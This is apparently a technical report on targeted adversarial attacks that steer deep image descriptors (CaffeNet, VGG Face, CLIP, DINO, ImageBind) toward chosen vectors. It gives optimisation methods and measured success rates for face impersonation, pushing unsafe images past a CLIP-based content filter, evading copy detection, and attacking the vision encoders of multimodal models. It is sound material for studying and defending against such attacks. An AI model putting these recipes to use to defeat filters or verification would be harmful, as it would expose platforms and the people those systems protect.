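# Targeted feature-space attacks on deep image descriptors and the image distortion they require

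## What is an image descriptor, and what does it mean to attack one?

An image descriptor is a list of numbers that a program computes from an image to compare it with other images. Two photographs of the same building should have descriptors that are close together, even if one was taken at dusk, and a photograph of a flower should have a descriptor far from both. A deep image descriptor is one that a neural network computes. The network's millions or billions of weights are trained on large image collections to make the distances between descriptors useful for comparing images.

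Someone who knows the network can attack the descriptor by altering the flower photograph, often by too little for a person to notice, until its descriptor is very close to the building's. A search with the altered photograph then returns buildings. Tolias, Radenovic and Chum (2019), in *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack*, proposed this as a privacy tool that could let a user check whether a search engine has indexed a private photograph without uploading it.

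### From pixels to a vector

A colour image has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. An image of 256 by 256 pixels is therefore a list of 196,608 values, or a point in a space with that many dimensions, called the input space. The network is a function f that turns the image x into a much shorter vector f(x), its descriptor. Descriptors lie in the feature space, which commonly has between a hundred and a few thousand dimensions.

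Older systems used hand-designed methods such as SIFT, and later ones used convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights across the image and records how strongly each pattern occurs at each position, and later layers do the same to the output of earlier ones. This produces a coarse grid with d numbers at every position. Pooling then reduces the grid to one number for each of the d patterns by taking the largest value, the sum, or a compromise called the generalised mean (GeM), which *Patch-wise Retrieval* (2025) describes as the dominant choice among convolutional descriptors. The system then divides the vector by its own length, so that every descriptor has length 1. In the pipeline of Tolias and colleagues, whitening then centres the descriptors, evens out their spread in different directions and scales them to unit length again.

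Most recent descriptors come from attention layers instead. Meta's DINOv3 (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) cuts the image above into 256 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The largest version turns each patch into a vector of 4,096 entries and passes the vectors through 40 layers. In each layer, every vector takes in a weighted mixture of the others, with weights computed from the vectors themselves. An extra vector, the CLS token, collects information from the whole image and serves as the descriptor. SigLIP 2, from Google DeepMind (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025), pools the patch vectors with a small final attention layer that learns how much each patch should count. It was trained on images with their captions, so images and sentences share one feature space and a sentence can serve as a query.

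All of these designs discard a great deal of information. Any continuous function from 196,608 dimensions to 4,096 must give some different images the same descriptor, so matching descriptors can't prove that two images are identical. This alone doesn't make an attack possible, because the images that share a descriptor might all look alike.

People use descriptors in several kinds of system:

- Image search ranks a collection by closeness to a query image. Suma, Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues (2026), in *ELViS*, describe the usual two stages: one descriptor per image yields a shortlist, and a slower comparison of many local descriptors, each covering a small part of the picture, puts the shortlist in order.
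- Copy detection compares uploads with a stored collection, as when social networks look for forbidden or copyrighted material, an example that Furon (2022), in *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality*, gives.
- Face verification accepts two photographs as the same person when their descriptors lie closer together than a fixed threshold.
- Perceptual hashing, in its neural form, rounds a descriptor to a short string of bits, so that near-copies get nearly the same string.
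- Multimodal models pass the output of a vision network to a language model. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares vision networks, DINOv3 among them, in this role.

Multimodal models often skip the pooling and pass on many vectors per image, so an attacker has several to match. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026) attacks such a model by aligning each vector of the altered image with the vector at the same position in the target image.

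### Comparing descriptors

The ℓ2 norm of a vector, written ‖v‖₂, is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The Euclidean distance between descriptors a and b is the length of their difference, ‖a − b‖₂. Cosine similarity depends only on the directions of the two vectors. It is their dot product a · b, the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

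The two measures can disagree. The vectors (1, 0) and (2, 0) have a cosine similarity of 1 and a distance of 1. Once every vector has length 1, though, the squared distance works out as

‖a − b‖₂² = 2 − 2(a · b),

so the distance falls exactly when the cosine rises, and both give the same order. *Pathology foundation models for training-free case retrieval in salivary gland tumors* (2026) relies on this equivalence to match patches of tumour images.

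Take a collection of five images whose descriptors have only two entries, and a query with the descriptor (1, 0):

| Item | Descriptor | Cosine similarity to query | Distance to query | Neighbour rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.283 | 1 |
| B | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.632 | 2 |
| C | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.6 | 0.894 | 3 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0 | 1.414 | 4 |
| E | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | 1.789 | 5 |

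Nearest-neighbour search sorts the items by distance, and an item's place in that order is its neighbour rank. If the system shows only the two nearest items, the user sees A and B but not C.

Now suppose the owner of C wants it to rank first. In Furon's notation, the rank before the attack is k_x = 3 and the target rank is k_t = 1. C's descriptor has to come within 0.283 of the query, the distance at which it ties with A. If it moves in a straight line toward the query, it has to move 0.612, or 68% of its original distance of 0.894. This fraction is the relative feature move, δ.

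The attacker doesn't need to own an item in the collection and can alter the query instead, as Tolias and colleagues do. Someone uploading a forbidden picture to a platform with copy detection can do the same, but their goal is to move the picture's descriptor away from that of the matching stored item.

### Measuring the change to the image

Images are also vectors, so the ℓ2 norm ‖x′ − x‖₂ is the Euclidean distance between the source image x and the altered image x′ over all their pixel values. The ℓ∞ norm of the same difference, ‖x′ − x‖∞, is the largest change to any single value. Under an ℓ∞ limit with pixel budget ε, an attacker may change every value in the image, but none by more than ε.

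These norms can rank the same two changes in opposite order. Shifting all 196,608 values of the 256-pixel image by 4/255, or four of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, produces a change with an ℓ∞ norm of about 0.016 and an ℓ2 norm of about 7. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 produces a change with both norms equal to 1. The faint change to every value is therefore seven times larger than the single-value change by ℓ2, but about sixty times smaller by ℓ∞. Neither norm measures what a person would notice, and a claim that an attack needs "little distortion" is ambiguous unless the norm is given.

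Research uses both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) sorts the standard attacks on classifiers by norm, with FGSM and PGD under ℓ∞ and DeepFool and CW under ℓ2. Budgets also vary widely. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* stays at or below 4/255, while *GapAttack* (2026) allows 32/255, about an eighth of the full range. Equal budgets aren't quite comparable across image sizes, because a larger image gives the attacker more pixels to change at the same ε. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* points this out when comparing its own attack with one that runs at higher resolution.

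### What an attacker can aim for

The best-known attacks change the label that a classifier assigns to an image. A classifier sorts images into a fixed set of classes, and the attacker looks for a small change to the image that makes the classifier assign any wrong class (an untargeted attack) or a particular class the attacker has picked (a targeted attack). A class covers a large region of feature space, and the altered image only has to land inside the target class's region, or outside the original one. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) call these altered images label adversaries, to distinguish them from feature adversaries, which imitate another image's internal vectors.

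Without any labels, an attacker can still push a descriptor away from where it was. Tolias and colleagues write this untargeted attack on retrieval as the search for an altered image x′ that minimises

f(x′) · f(x) + λ‖x′ − x‖₂².

The first term is the cosine similarity between the new descriptor and the old one, the second penalises change to the picture, and λ sets their relative weight. A person might do this to a holiday photograph so that it can stay public without turning up in image searches. The descriptor can move in almost any direction away from the old one.

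A targeted attack in feature space leaves far less freedom. The attacker picks a target vector y and needs an altered image whose descriptor lies within a small tolerance η of it:

‖f(x′) − y‖₂ ≤ η, while ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) state the problem in nearly this form, where y is the descriptor of a target image and there is a choice of norm for the pixels. They call their attack the first targeted attack on pre-trained encoders, but this is questionable because Tolias and colleagues had steered retrieval networks to chosen descriptors seven years earlier.

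Their experiment does show how much an attacker can achieve without knowing what the descriptor is used for. They trained a second network to produce a separate small change for each source image that would move its descriptor toward the target image's, then passed the altered images to classifiers that the attack had never used. They tested ten encoders trained on the small-image collection CIFAR-10, with attack images from the same collection. When the classifier also sorted CIFAR-10 pictures, the altered images received the target's label almost every time. When it sorted a set of animal photographs, they received that label 61% of the time on average, with a range of 21% to 98% across encoders. Identical descriptors would have forced the same label, so in the failed cases the altered images' descriptors did not match the target's, though they may have come close.

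The target vector can also come from text. *GapAttack* uses networks that map images and text into one feature space, and it changes an image to move its vector towards that of a target text. It counts the attack as successful if the target class ranks among the top ten of 1,000, which is a looser criterion than a close match between vectors.

Most of this work assumes white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the network completely, including its weights, pooling and input size, and can calculate how each pixel value affects the descriptor. This assumption is plausible because Meta and Google DeepMind have released the models described above for anyone to use, and the attacker in Lei and colleagues downloads the encoder. An attack transfers if the altered image also works on a network it was not made for.

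The same symbols mean different things in different papers. For instance, several authors write δ for the change to the pixels, while Furon uses it for the relative move in feature space. The rest of this report uses the symbols as follows.

| Symbol | Meaning | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| x, x′ | Source image and altered image | Carrier or origin; adversarial image |
| x_t | Target image, which the attacker imitates | Guide, threat image |
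| f(x) | Descriptor of x | Feature, embedding, representation |
| y | Target vector, equal to f(x_t) if there is a target image | |
| ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖₂ | Feature distortion | |
| ‖x′ − x‖₂ or ‖x′ − x‖∞ | Input distortion | Size of the perturbation |
| ε | Pixel budget, the largest change allowed to any one value | δ in Sabour and colleagues |
| δ | Relative feature move: feature distortion divided by the original distance to the query's descriptor | |
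| k_x, k_t | Neighbour rank before the attack, and the rank aimed at | |
| ℓ (alone) | Local intrinsic dimension: how fast the count of neighbours grows with distance around a point | LID |
| C | Lipschitz constant: descriptors never differ by more than C times the distance between the images | |

### How far the vector moves, and what moves it

Furon separates the question of how far a descriptor must move to change a search result from the question of what change to the image produces that move. The distances between the query and the items around it are enough to answer the first, without reference to pixels, but the answer to the second depends on the network.

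The distance a descriptor must move in feature space does not determine how much the image must change. A network responds strongly to some changes in its input and weakly to others, so even a short move in some feature-space directions can require a large change to the image. A Lipschitz constant gives a lower bound on the image distortion, but the distortion required may be far larger. There may also be no image with the descriptor the attacker wants, because f need not be surjective, meaning that its outputs may not fill the feature space.

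The toy collection contains such a case. The straight line from C towards the query ends at about (0.87, −0.25), a vector of length 0.91, which a network that scales every descriptor to length 1 cannot produce from any image. C's owner has to aim for a point on the unit circle instead, such as (0.96, −0.28), which is just as close to the query, though reaching it raises δ from 0.68 to 0.71. The five vectors in the table are not enough to determine whether any image within the pixel budget has that descriptor.

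## How does an attacker move a descriptor to a chosen target?

An attacker finds the altered image by numerical optimisation. The network's weights stay fixed while a program adjusts the pixel values to bring the descriptor as close as possible to the target vector. Sabour and colleagues gave the problem its standard form. Among all images that differ from the source image x by less than ε at every pixel value, they look for the one that minimises

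‖f(x′) − f(x_t)‖₂², subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ < ε,

where x_t is the target image. Any other target vector y can take the place of f(x_t). The attacker can also choose which layer of the network to match. Sabour and colleagues mostly used the second-to-last layer of image classifiers, where the network has summarised the picture but has not yet assigned a label. They kept ε at 10 of the 255 steps for most images instead of tuning it each time, and raised it only for layers close to the input.

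### Why gradients are enough

Write r = f(x′) − y for the difference that still separates the descriptor from its target. The gradient of half the squared distance, with respect to the pixel values, is

∇ ½‖f(x′) − y‖₂² = Jᵀr,

where J is the Jacobian of the network at x′. Each pixel value gets one number, which adds up its effects on all the descriptor entries, weighted by how far each entry is from where it should be. Subtracting a small multiple of the gradient from the image brings the descriptor closer to y.

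In a small example, an image has three pixel values and its descriptor has two entries. The first entry rises by 1 per unit of the first pixel value and by 2 per unit of the third. The second entry rises by 1 per unit of either the second or the third pixel value. If the descriptor differs from its target by r = (−0.3, 0.1), the gradient is (−0.3, 0.1, −0.5), and a step of one tenth against it changes the pixel values by (0.03, −0.01, 0.05). The remaining difference is (−0.17, 0.14), so its length falls from 0.316 to 0.220. The length falls even though the second entry moves away from its target, because the first moves much closer to its own. With a pixel budget of 0.04, the attacker has to limit the third change to 0.04, and the distance falls only to 0.230.

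The Jacobians of real image encoders are very large. In *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, Salman, Shams and Liu (2024) attacked the image encoder of ImageBind, a Meta model that maps images, text, sound and other data into one feature space. The encoder's Jacobian has 1,024 rows and 150,528 columns, or about 154 million entries. The attacker doesn't need to construct this matrix, because backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, computes Jᵀr directly in one forward and one backward pass through the network.

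Small pixel changes can move a descriptor a long way because an image has so many pixels. Suppose one descriptor entry has a derivative of only 0.0001, positive or negative, with respect to each of 150,528 pixel values. If the attacker changes every value by 4/255 and picks each sign to match the derivative, the entry moves by about 0.24. If the signs are random, most of the effects cancel and the entry typically moves by about 0.0006. Salman and colleagues measured a similar gap on ImageBind, where the descriptor changed about a hundred times faster along the directions their search found than along random ones.

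When descriptors have length 1, maximising their cosine similarity to the target solves the same problem.

### Turning the gradient into an image

Attack methods differ in how they choose each step and how they keep the image close to the source. Sabour and colleagues used L-BFGS-B, a general-purpose optimiser that chooses each step using the loss's curvature, which it estimates from the last few gradients. An ℓ∞ limit sets a lower and an upper bound on each pixel value, and L-BFGS-B can enforce such bounds (the "B" in its name) directly.

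Most later attacks use projected gradient descent (PGD), which is simpler. The program takes a step against the gradient, and if any pixel value is now more than ε from its original, resets it to the nearest allowed value. It then repeats the process. Shams, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?*, apply this procedure to the squared distance above. Variants change the step rule, for example by shrinking the step when progress slows.

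A penalty can replace the fixed limit. The attacker then minimises

‖f(x′) − y‖₂² + λ‖x′ − x‖₂²

over all valid images. Sabour and colleagues were extending an attack on classifiers by Szegedy and colleagues (2014), which had this shape, with a classification loss in place of the feature distance and a search over the weight to find the smallest change that produced the wrong label. The two forms suit different questions. A budget fixes how much the image may change, and the search returns the closest descriptor it can find. A penalty charges for every change, so the attacker has to try several values of λ to learn how much distortion a given closeness costs, and no single pixel value has a guaranteed limit. The penalty also keeps the descriptor from quite reaching its target. At an exact match the feature term has no gradient, but the penalty still pulls the image back towards the source,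 so the search settles a little short of y.

Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, wanted something cheaper than L-BFGS-B for attacking face recognition. Their method, layerwise origin-target synthesis (LOTS), follows the gradient of the same squared distance toward any vector the attacker specifies. Each round has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient at the current image.
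2. Divide it by its largest entry, so that the most affected pixel value changes by exactly one of the 255 steps.
3. Subtract the result and clip all values to the valid range.
4. Round a copy to whole numbers and test whether its descriptor is close enough to the target.

The unrounded image carries over to the next iteration, so changes too small to survive rounding can build up. Testing the rounded copy matters because an ordinary image file stores whole numbers, and a match that depends on fractional values could disappear when the attacker saves the image. LOTS sets no limit on how much the pixels can change. It stops as soon as the descriptor is close enough to the target, so the distortion depends on how much change that required.

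### Where the search can stall

The search ends when no small permitted change brings the descriptor closer to the target, which can happen while it is still far away. The simplest cause is that many pixel values have reached the limit set by the budget ε and can't move further in the direction that would reduce the distance. In that case, a larger ε helps.

The gradient can also vanish while r is still large. Jᵀr is zero when r is perpendicular to every direction in which small pixel changes can move the descriptor. For descriptors of length 1, this happens if the target is the exact opposite of the current descriptor, because every small move on the sphere is then perpendicular to r. A more common cause is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which many networks apply between layers. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so an entry that is well below zero before the ReLU stays at zero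 after it under any small change. That entry contributes nothing to the gradient, even if matching the target requires a positive value. Rozsa and colleagues read their descriptors just before the ReLU.

An untargeted attack, which pushes a descriptor away from its original position, starts at that position, where r is zero and the gradient vanishes. The algorithm in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) therefore adds random noise of about one millionth of the pixel range before the first step.

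The distance to the target descriptor is not a convex function of the pixels, so descent can get stuck in a local minimum, where no small change to the image reduces the distance even though a better image exists elsewhere. A stalled search is weak evidence that the target is unreachable, because another starting point, step size or optimiser might succeed.

### Sabour's experiments on CaffeNet

Sabour and colleagues used CaffeNet in their main experiments. CaffeNet is an early convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. It takes 154,587 pixel values as input, and its FC7 layer, the second of its three final fully connected layers, outputs 4,096 numbers. The test set had over 20,000 pairs of source and target images. The 20 sources included photographs from ImageNet and some from Wikipedia. Most targets were training images, three from each of the 1,000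 ImageNet classes.

The natural measure of success is the remaining distance to the target divided by the original distance, ‖f(x′) − y‖₂ / ‖f(x) − y‖₂. A value of 1 means no progress, and a value below 0.5 means the altered image's descriptor is less than half as far from the target as the original's. At ε = 5, the search brought this ratio below 0.8 in 99.9% of pairs. The averages at FC7, with ε in steps of 255, were as follows.

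| Weights of the network | ε = 5 | ε = 10 | ε = 15 | ε = 20 | ε = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Random, orthonormal | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Random | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

In the trained network, raising ε from 5 to 10 removes more than half of the remaining distance, but raising it from 15 to 25 helps very little. Layers near the input were harder to match.

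Moving an image's descriptor towards the target's usually changed its predicted label to the target's as well, although the optimisation never used labels. In a separate test on 100 random pairs at ε = 10, CaffeNet gave the altered image the target's label in 95% of cases and never gave it the source's label. The other networks tested, including AlexNet and GoogLeNet, gave the target's label in 97% to 100% of cases.

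A ratio of 0.12 is small, but having the right neighbours matters more for image search. Sabour and colleagues compared the altered image's three nearest neighbours with the target's, excluding the target itself. On CaffeNet, all three matched for 71% of pairs and at least two for 95%. On GoogLeNet, all three matched for 87% and at least two for every pair. The altered descriptors also fit a simple statistical model of natural descriptors near the target about as well as natural neighbours did, so a system that screens for unusual descriptors would have trouble spotting them.

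Matching a whole descriptor replaces most of the active units, while an attack on the label alone can leave many more of them in place. Of the FC7 units that were active for the source image or the altered image, 12% were active for both after a descriptor attack, compared with 39% after a label attack.

#### Does a linear approximation explain the attack?

A popular explanation of adversarial images, from Goodfellow and colleagues (2014), is that networks are too close to linear, so many tiny pixel changes add up, as in the calculation with 150,528 values above. To test whether this explained their results, Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation at the source image, f(x) + J(x′ − x), and looked for the best image under the same pixel limit. At FC7, the resulting images never came closer to the target than 80% of the original distance. The full search, which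 computes a new gradient at each new image, reduced the distance to half or less even at the second convolutional layer when the pixel limit was large enough.

So the first gradient points in the right direction, but the Jacobian changes too much within the budget for that gradient to determine the whole path. Salman and colleagues put more emphasis on linearity. When they gradually blended a source image into its altered version, the similarity of the ImageBind descriptors changed roughly linearly. The two findings are compatible because a network can respond linearly along a line found by a long search, even though the Jacobian at the source would not have identified that line. The blending plot also covers only one pair of images, on a very different network.

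#### Random weights and failures

The last two rows of the table come from versions of CaffeNet with random weights. When the random weights were orthonormal, meaning that each layer's weight vectors were at right angles and of equal length, the attack worked almost exactly as well as on the trained network. With ordinary random weights, it needed a larger budget but reached similar results by ε = 25. This kind of attack is therefore possible without training on photographs, and Sabour and colleagues suggest that the network's structure is one significant factor.

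Their method worked on some low-resolution images and hand-drawn characters, such as the digits in MNIST, but for others they had to raise ε until traces of the target image were visible. On a version of CaffeNet fine-tuned on Flickr Style, a collection of photographs sorted by visual style, they could easily match the final class scores, but at FC7 the search often ended far from the target. They guess that fine-tuning had distorted the layer so that Euclidean distance there no longer meant much. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and a poor local minimum would produce the same result.

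### Impersonating 2,622 faces

Rozsa and colleagues tested LOTS on face recognition with VGG Face, a convolutional network trained on photographs of 2,622 people, mostly celebrities. For each person, they averaged the FC7 descriptors of up to 50 photographs into a template. They counted a new photograph as that person if its descriptor lay within a fixed distance of the template, and set the distance so that one in a thousand comparisons between different people would pass. These templates were the attack's targets, so a target did not have to be the descriptor of any actual photograph.

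The attack started from twelve photographs, six of people the network had been trained on and six of people it had not. It altered each photograph to impersonate every other person in the collection, in about 31,000 attempts of at most 500 steps each. Every attempt succeeded, under both Euclidean and cosine distance. The changes to the images were faint. For the people outside the training set, a structural similarity score on which 1 means identical averaged between 0.987 and 0.996, depending on the person and the distance measure.

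The same photographs succeeded slightly less often against VGG Face's own classifier, at just above 98%. For each source, the attack failed on between 41 and 45 identities, and they were largely the same ones every time. Rozsa and colleagues suspect that the network has trouble recognising these people in the first place. The distance-based results support this. LOTS did get within the threshold of those people's templates, so the difficulty probably lay in the classifier and not in moving the descriptor.

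This standard is looser than the one Sabour and colleagues used. The cosine threshold admits any descriptor with a similarity of at least about 0.85 to the template. A face system needs that tolerance because two ordinary photographs of one person differ, but it also helps the attacker.

### Results on CLIP, DINO and other current encoders

CaffeNet and VGG Face are now of historical interest. Current encoders learn from far more images, often with CLIP, which matches images to captions, or DINO, which uses images alone. The same optimisation works on them with few changes, but authors report success in so many different ways that their results are hard to compare with Sabour's.

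Salman and colleagues report that matching descriptors on ImageBind worked for every pair they tried. The model's image encoder is a large CLIP transformer with 630 million weights. The method took about 25,000 steps with a small step size and about 3,000 with a large one. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023) reports a stronger result on the same model with targets from another kind of data, such as text. In every experiment, the altered input ended up much closer to its target than the target's natural counterpart was.

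Shams and colleagues report average similarities for their attacks on networks that classify photographs of the retina, blood cells and skin lesions. They chose target images with a different diagnosis.

| Image collection | Cosine similarity to the source's descriptor | Cosine similarity to the target's descriptor |
|---|---|---|
| APTOS 2019 (retina) | 0.34 | 0.84 |
| RFMiD 2020 (retina) | 0.37 | 0.77 |
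| BloodMNIST | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| DermaMNIST | 0.28 | 0.87 |

On APTOS, the typical pixel value changed by about two of the 255 steps, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 81% to about 6%. Roughly three quarters of the altered images received the target's label. Shams and colleagues say they matched the descriptors closely every time and attribute the remaining quarter to classifier errors. Average similarities of 0.77 and 0.84 don't fit that claim well, since an exact match would score 1. The limit on pixel changes doesn't seem to have been the obstacle either, because raising ε from 0.02 to 0.10 of the pixel range barely changed the success rate. The search had probably stalled, or stopped early, for some other reason.

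#### Image filters and adversarial training

Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, attacked a filter for pornographic images. The filter compares each new image with 1,500 labelled ones and copies the label of the nearest, which is "safe", "unsafe" or an intermediate class. The attacker knows the encoder but not the 1,500 images, and instead collects 16 other images of the class to be imitated and minimises the summed squared distance to their descriptors. For descriptors u and y₁ to y₁₆ of length 1, this sum is

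32 − 2u · (y₁ + … + y₁₆),

so the attack in effect aims at the average direction of the 16, which need not be the descriptor of any image. It ran for 200 steps with ε = 8/255.

| Encoder | Unsafe images labelled safe, before → after | Safe images labelled unsafe, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ConvNeXt-B) | 0.2% → 89.0% | 4.0% → 89.2% |
| DINO (ViT-B/16) | 2.8% → 77.1% | 10.2% → 82.5% |
| DreamSim, a combination of three encoders | 0.2% → 84.0% | 3.6% → 96.0% |
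| CLIP, adversarially trained | 1.2% → 18.6% | 7.2% → 34.2% |
| DINO, adversarially trained | 12.0% → 26.9% | 11.0% → 36.7% |

The first three encoders barely resisted the attack. For the last two, Croce and colleagues trained the encoder further on attacked images, so that changing each pixel value by up to 4/255 would barely move the descriptor. This made the attack far less effective when pixel values could change by up to 8/255, though it still got about one in five unsafe images past the CLIP-based filter.

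A defence can look strong only because it makes the gradients less useful and the attacker's search stalls. Croce and colleagues checked for this in a related task, in which the encoders judge which of two images is more like a third. More attack steps made little difference, an attack that uses no gradients did no better, and a large enough budget defeated the encoders completely. These results are consistent with the adversarially trained encoders needing larger changes to the image.

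They also ran the search with no source image to preserve, starting from plain grey and maximising the similarity to a photograph's descriptor. The search produced noise with ordinary CLIP, but a recognisable picture of the photograph's subject with the adversarially trained version. An attacker on ordinary CLIP can evidently reach a target descriptor with an image that a person would not associate with the target.

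#### Is DINOv2 harder to attack?

In *Backbone is All You Need* (2026), however, neither the paper's own attack nor PGD succeeded more than 62% of the time against a detector of AI-generated images built on a frozen DINOv2 encoder. The paper, which also tested detectors built on other frozen encoders, attributes this result to the stability of DINOv2's feature space. It says this stability comes from training on whole images and patches together.

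This explanation is hard to reconcile with *Robustness Tokens* (2025), in which an untargeted white-box attack moved DINOv2's features almost to right angles with the originals. The average cosine similarity was 0.09 for the small version of the network and 0.05 for the base version, and classification accuracy dropped to zero. An attack can therefore move the descriptor a long way, but moving it in the particular direction that a detector depends on may still be harder. Neither experiment measured how close an attack can bring DINOv2 to a chosen vector.

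In *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) attack DINOv3 without using gradients. Each target is the average descriptor of an ImageNet class. The attack starts with a white canvas, changes one randomly chosen colour value at a time, and keeps the change if the similarity to the target rises. After 50,000 trials per target, the intended target ranked first among 1,000 for 86% of the canvases. The canvases had an average similarity of 0.54 to their targets, against 0.58 for real photographs of the class. This shows that DINOv3 descriptors can be steered, but not that a faint change to a photograph would be enough, because the attack had no source photograph to preserve and no limit on the change to a single value.

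#### Text targets, and the cost of an attack

With a text target, even a successful attack stays far from an exact match. Gupta and colleagues found that, on CLIP, real photographs had an average cosine similarity of 0.27 to the caption naming their class. Yang and Zhou (2026) altered photographs to match captions on CLIP, its adversarially trained variants and SigLIP in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* Their standard 20-step attack reached similarities of up to 0.49, and PGD with 100 steps reached 0.63, both well above the average Gupta and colleagues found for real photographs.

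Although the 100-step attack increased similarity further, a separate classifier detected at least as much evidence of the target after the 20-step attack. On ordinary CLIP, Yang and Zhou found essentially no correlation between an image's gain in similarity and its gain in that evidence. A high score on the attacked encoder therefore shows that the descriptor has moved, but indicates little about how other networks respond to the image.

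White-box attacks on an encoder also need little computation. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* compared an attack on the whole of Granite-Vision-3.2-2B, a model that describes images in words, with an attack on its vision encoder alone. On one Nvidia H100 processor, the attack on the whole model could run for more than 20 minutes without producing a successful adversarial image, while the attack on the encoder finished in about 100 seconds and used much less memory.

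## How far must a descriptor move to change a search result?

Changing a search result often requires moving a descriptor much less than Sabour and colleagues did to achieve close matches on CaffeNet. To reach the top ten, an item ranked hundredth may have to cover only 7% of its distance to the query, or it may have to cover 37%, depending mostly on how tightly the neighbours are packed at that distance.

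### The shortest move that works

Suppose an item's descriptor f(x) lies at distance D from the query's descriptor q, and the item now in place k_t lies at the smaller distance t. The attacker needs a new position y for the first item, no further than t from q. By the triangle inequality,

D ≤ ‖f(x) − y‖₂ + ‖y − q‖₂ ≤ ‖f(x) − y‖₂ + t,

so the move is at least D − t long. A move straight toward the query has exactly this length. As a fraction of the original distance, it is

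δ = 1 − t/D.

This formula gives the 0.68 for item C in the toy collection. The point y at the end of this line is the closest acceptable point in feature space, though it may be a poor target for an image. A Lipschitz constant converts the absolute length of the move, δD, into a bound on the change to the image.

An attacker who can measure t and D needs no further theory to calculate δ. Predicting δ from the ranks alone requires assuming how the number of neighbours grows with distance.

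### Local intrinsic dimension

Let F(r) be the probability that a random item, from the same source as the collection, lies within distance r of the query. If items are spread evenly over a flat surface, doubling r multiplies F(r) by 4. In three dimensions it multiplies F(r) by 8, and in m dimensions by 2 to the power m. Local intrinsic dimension works backwards from the growth to the dimension. Furon assumes that there is a number ℓ for which

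F((1 − δ)r) / F(r) → (1 − δ)^ℓ as r → 0,

for every δ between 0 and 1. Close to the query, in other words, F behaves like a power of the distance, and ℓ is the power. Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2016), in *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, define ℓ through the derivative of F, as the limit of r F′(r)/F(r). This is the percentage by which F grows when r grows by one per cent.

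Increasing a neighbourhood's radius by 10% multiplies the number of items in it by about 1.6 when ℓ = 5 and by about 17 when ℓ = 30. When ℓ = 30, most of the items are therefore near the neighbourhood's outer edge, at almost the same distance from the query, so a descriptor that moves slightly closer to the query outranks many of them.

The value of ℓ need not be a whole number and can be far below the number of entries in a descriptor. Each query has its own ℓ, so the value can vary within a collection. In *The Role of Local Dimensionality Measures in Benchmarking Nearest Neighbor Search*, Aumüller and Ceccarello use this variation to pick easy and hard queries from the same real-world data.

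### The Hill estimator

Nobody knows F for a real collection, so ℓ has to come from the observed distances. If F follows a power law inside the radius D, an item within that radius lies closer than r with probability (r/D)^ℓ. The natural logarithm of D divided by the item's distance then has an average value of 1/ℓ. The Hill estimator takes the average over the nearest neighbours and inverts it. For sorted distances d₁ to d_k,

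ℓ̂ = [ (1/(k − 1)) · Σ log(d_k/d_i) ]⁻¹, with i running from 1 to k − 1.

The five distances in the toy collection give four logarithms, 1.84, 1.04, 0.69 and 0.24. Their average is 0.95, so the estimate is 1.05. This is close to the correct value of 1, because the descriptors lie on a circle, which is one-dimensional, but with only four ratios the agreement is largely luck.

Using more neighbours reduces the noise in the estimate of ℓ. A variance formula in Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, implies a standard error of about 10% with 100 neighbours, if items are spread evenly across the neighbourhood. A true ℓ of 30 could therefore easily be estimated as 27 or 33.

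More neighbours also mean a larger neighbourhood, where ℓ may differ. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization* (2026), which applies this estimator to the embeddings of AI models, treats the number of neighbours as a choice of spatial scale. Denti and colleagues show how a short scale can give the wrong dimension. They placed 5,000 points along a spiral in three dimensions, with one random number fixing each position, and added a little noise. An estimator that uses only the two nearest neighbours gave a dimension of 2.99 instead of 1, because distances that short mainly reflected the noise.

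Amsaleg and colleagues (2022), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Estimation within Tight Localities*, note that estimators of intrinsic dimensionality generally need neighbourhoods of hundreds of points. This is awkward for data with many small natural groups, such as a handful of photographs of one building. They propose a method that works with smaller neighbourhoods.

### The typical move

An item ranks k_x when about k_x of the n items in the collection lie within its distance D, so F(D) is roughly k_x/n. In the same way, F(t) is roughly k_t/n. Dividing one by the other removes n:

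k_t/k_x ≈ F(t)/F(D) ≈ (t/D)^ℓ.

Solving for t/D gives the typical relative move,

δ ≈ 1 − (k_t/k_x)^(1/ℓ).

When ℓ is large, this is close to log(k_x/k_t)/ℓ, so the move depends far more on the dimension ℓ than on the ranks. Doubling ℓ halves the move, while squaring the rank ratio, say from 10 to 100, only doubles it.

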